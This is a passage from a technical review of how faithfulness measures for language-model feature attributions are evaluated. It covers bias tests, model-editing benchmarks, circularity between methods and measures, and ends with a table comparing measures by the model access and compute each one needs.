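Kamp and colleagues then checked whether sufficiency and comprehensiveness would expose the bias, using the sequences with a wider range of punctuation marks. All six attribution methods scored between −0.07 and 0.01 on both measures, and plain gradients scored 0.00. They conclude that the measures cannot detect this kind of bias in a model that has failed to learn its task.

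This is weaker evidence against the measures than it seems, because if no token affects the output, removing any token should change nothing and zero is the correct result. The problem is that the measures use only the ranking of tokens, and every ranking has a top token even when no token matters. A measure that also uses the sizes of the scores, such as infidelity, could penalise an attribution that predicts a large effect where there is none.

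The choice of output may also have hidden real effects. Kamp and colleagues write that they tracked the probability of the correct label, which was random. Suppose removing the first token always raises the probability of label 1 by 0.2. The probability of the correct label then rises by 0.2 in the half of the sequences where that label is 1 and falls by 0.2 in the half where it is 0, so the average change is zero even though the token has a clear effect. Tracking the probability of the label the model predicted would avoid this.

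Kamp and colleagues also found a warning sign of bias that requires no perturbation. In all six combinations of model and artificial dataset, the method whose top-ranked positions differed most from the other methods' was also the most biased towards certain positions. An outlier is therefore suspect, but agreement is less informative, because methods that share most of their computation will share their mistakes.

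### Edited models

For generative models, the closest work to Chan and colleagues' comparison is *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025), but it tests measures for explanations that a model writes in sentences, not for feature attributions.

They avoid random explanations by editing one copy of a model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both copies answer "No", but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second, so a good measure applied to the first copy should score it higher than "Rihanna is a lawyer". The main experiments make the edit by adding a statement to the prompt, and a follow-up makes it by changing the model's weights.

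Zaman and Srivastava ran four tasks on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. No measure beat chance on every task with both models. The measure they rate best overall replaces the model's written reasoning with dots and records how far the probability of its answer falls. On the fact-checking task, its diagnosticity was 0.82 with Qwen but 0.28 with Gemma. A measure that works well on one language model may therefore do worse than chance on another, so Chan and colleagues' ranking may not hold for every model.

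They also report that measures based on changes in probability are more diagnostic than measures that record only whether the answer changed. This table compares the two versions on fact-checking with Qwen:

| What happens to the written reasoning | Records a changed answer | Records the change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced with dots | 0.008 | 0.824 |
| Cut short | 0.030 | 0.752 |
| Mistakes added | 0.074 | 0.493 |
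| Paraphrased | 0.278 | 0.561 |

The gap between the flip and probability versions is exaggerated. The scoring formula gives half a point for a tie, so a measure that never separates two explanations should score 0.5. Scores near zero suggest that ties were counted as failures. With half a point for each tie, the flip version could score up to 0.504 for dots, well below the probability version's 0.824, but up to 0.639 for paraphrasing, above the probability version's 0.561. For added mistakes, using probabilities raises the score from 0.074 to 0.493, which is only chance level. The results for dots and for reasoning cut short support using probabilities, but those for paraphrasing and added mistakes are inconclusive.

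The known answer is also right only if the edit worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by testing whether the edited model gave the supposedly faithful explanation a higher probability than the unfaithful one. It nearly always did on fact-checking, but it did so less than half the time on a task about analogies between cities and countries. A measure's errors on the analogy task may therefore come from failed edits rather than from a flaw in the measure.

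Researchers could adapt the idea to attributions by editing two copies of a model so that both give the same answer but rely on different words of the prompt. They could then compute an attribution for each copy and check whether a measure ranks the tested copy's own attribution above the other copy's. This test would not need random scores, but it would not work with an attribution method that gave both copies the same scores.

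### When the test resembles the method

A measure may also favour an attribution method because the two compute nearly the same thing. The importance correlation is the clearest case. It compares each token's score with the fall in probability that occlusion uses as its score, so occlusion gets a correlation of 1 on every input.

This circularity also affects the comparison of measures. Occlusion was one of the six settings in Chan and colleagues' pool. If each setting was equally likely to be drawn, the importance correlation was correct by definition on about a sixth of its pairs. Leaving those pairs out would lower its average diagnosticity from 66.9% to about 60% on BERT, and from 71.0% to about 65% on the CNN. The other measures share less with occlusion, but all six remove tokens, as do occlusion and LIME.

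Some of this advantage is fair. If faithfulness is relative to a stated set of changes, as Madsen and colleagues define it, a method can be the best for deletions and poor for replacements. Occlusion also isn't guaranteed a high comprehensiveness score, because it removes one token at a time while comprehensiveness removes several together, and the separate effects may not predict the joint one.

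An attribution method gains an unfair advantage when it shares a side effect with the test used to score it. Suppose the target value starts at 0.90, and deleting "Japan" lowers it by 0.55, deleting "capital" by 0.20, and deleting "the" by 0.30 because the sentence no longer parses. Occlusion ranks "Japan" and "the" highest, while another method ranks "Japan" and "capital" highest. If the effects add up, a test that deletes each method's top two words gives occlusion 0.85 and the other method 0.75. If the evaluator replaces words with plausible alternatives instead, swapping "the" for "a" might lower the target value by only 0.01. If replacing "Japan" and "capital" has the same effect as deleting them, occlusion then scores 0.56 and the other method still scores 0.75.

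The usual remedy is therefore to perturb the input differently in the test than in the attribution. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh do this by having a second model rewrite the top-ranked words. But every perturbation resembles some attribution method, and theirs seems to favor gradient norms. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution depends on such choices, because each method has to define what counts as an absent feature and what to compare the input with. They add that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. Using two or three unrelated perturbations is safer than looking for a neutral one. If a method scores best under all of them, its resemblance to any single test can't explain the result.

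Tuning a method to the measure used to judge it creates a second kind of circularity. A search for the ranking with the highest comprehensiveness will outscore other methods on comprehensiveness whether or not the measure is good. The same risk arises when researchers propose a measure and an attribution method together, as Huang and Chan did, and choose the method's settings by its results on that measure. Using separate prompts for tuning and testing would keep the method from fitting the quirks of particular prompts, but the method could still score well because of a flaw in the measure. Testing the method on a measure that wasn't used to design it guards against that too.

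Planted tokens are the most independent check, because the evaluator compares the ranking with a known answer without perturbing the input. On BERT, the best method in that test was the gradient norm, which removes no words. LIME came second or close to it in most conditions, so its good results elsewhere aren't due only to the use of deletion tests.

### Choosing a measure

No experiment has ranked all the measures on language models, so the choice depends mainly on the question being asked and the evaluator's access to the model. The table shows how much computation it takes to test one attribution, excluding the run on the original prompt. The figures for comprehensiveness and sufficiency are based on the usual five rationale sizes, and those for the soft versions are based on 19 retaining probabilities with 15 random masks each. $T$ is the length of the output in tokens.

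Re-scoring and regeneration differ most in compute when the output is a whole text. With 20 perturbed prompts and a 100-token answer, re-scoring takes 20 passes. Regenerating ten 100-token samples per prompt takes 20,000, although a pass that adds one token takes less compute than a pass over the whole text.

| Measure | What it reads | What it misses | Access needed | Forward passes | Question it suits |
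|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip test | Whether the top prediction changes | Any shift that leaves the top token in place | Output text | 1 for the flip rate; up to one per input token for the flip fraction | Would the decision change without this word? |
| Change in probability or log-probability | How likely the target is | What replaces the target; differences between large falls, if it uses plain probability | Target's probability | 1 per perturbed prompt | How much does this word support this token? |
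| Distance between distributions | Shifts anywhere in the vocabulary | Whether the target rose or fell; which tokens changed | Full next-token distribution | 1 per perturbed prompt | How much does this word affect the whole prediction at this position? |
| Contrast with a foil | Odds of the target against a named alternative | Effects on all other tokens, and effects that the target and foil share | Probabilities or logits of both tokens | 1 per perturbed prompt | Why this token and not that one? |
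| Comprehensiveness | Fall in the target's probability without the top-ranked words | Words with a redundant copy elsewhere; sizes of the scores | Target's probability | 5 | Does the prediction depend on these words? |
| Sufficiency | Fall in the target's probability with only the top-ranked words | Differences between small fragments, which all leave the target near zero; sizes of the scores | Target's probability | 5 | Are these words enough for the prediction? |
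| Soft versions | Change in output when scores set the masking rates | Differences in quality, if methods keep unequal amounts of text | Input embeddings and full next-token distribution | 285 for each of the two | Is the credit divided among the words in the right proportions? |
| Re-scoring a whole text | Probability of the original text under a perturbed prompt | Influence that passes through the generated prefix; what the model would write instead | Probabilities for a text the evaluator supplies | 1 per perturbed prompt | What in the prompt made this text likely? |
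| Regeneration | Similarity between a new text and the original | Changes that the similarity score ignores; reliance on facts that the model also remembers | Output text | About $T$ per sample, for each perturbed prompt | What would the model have written without these words? |
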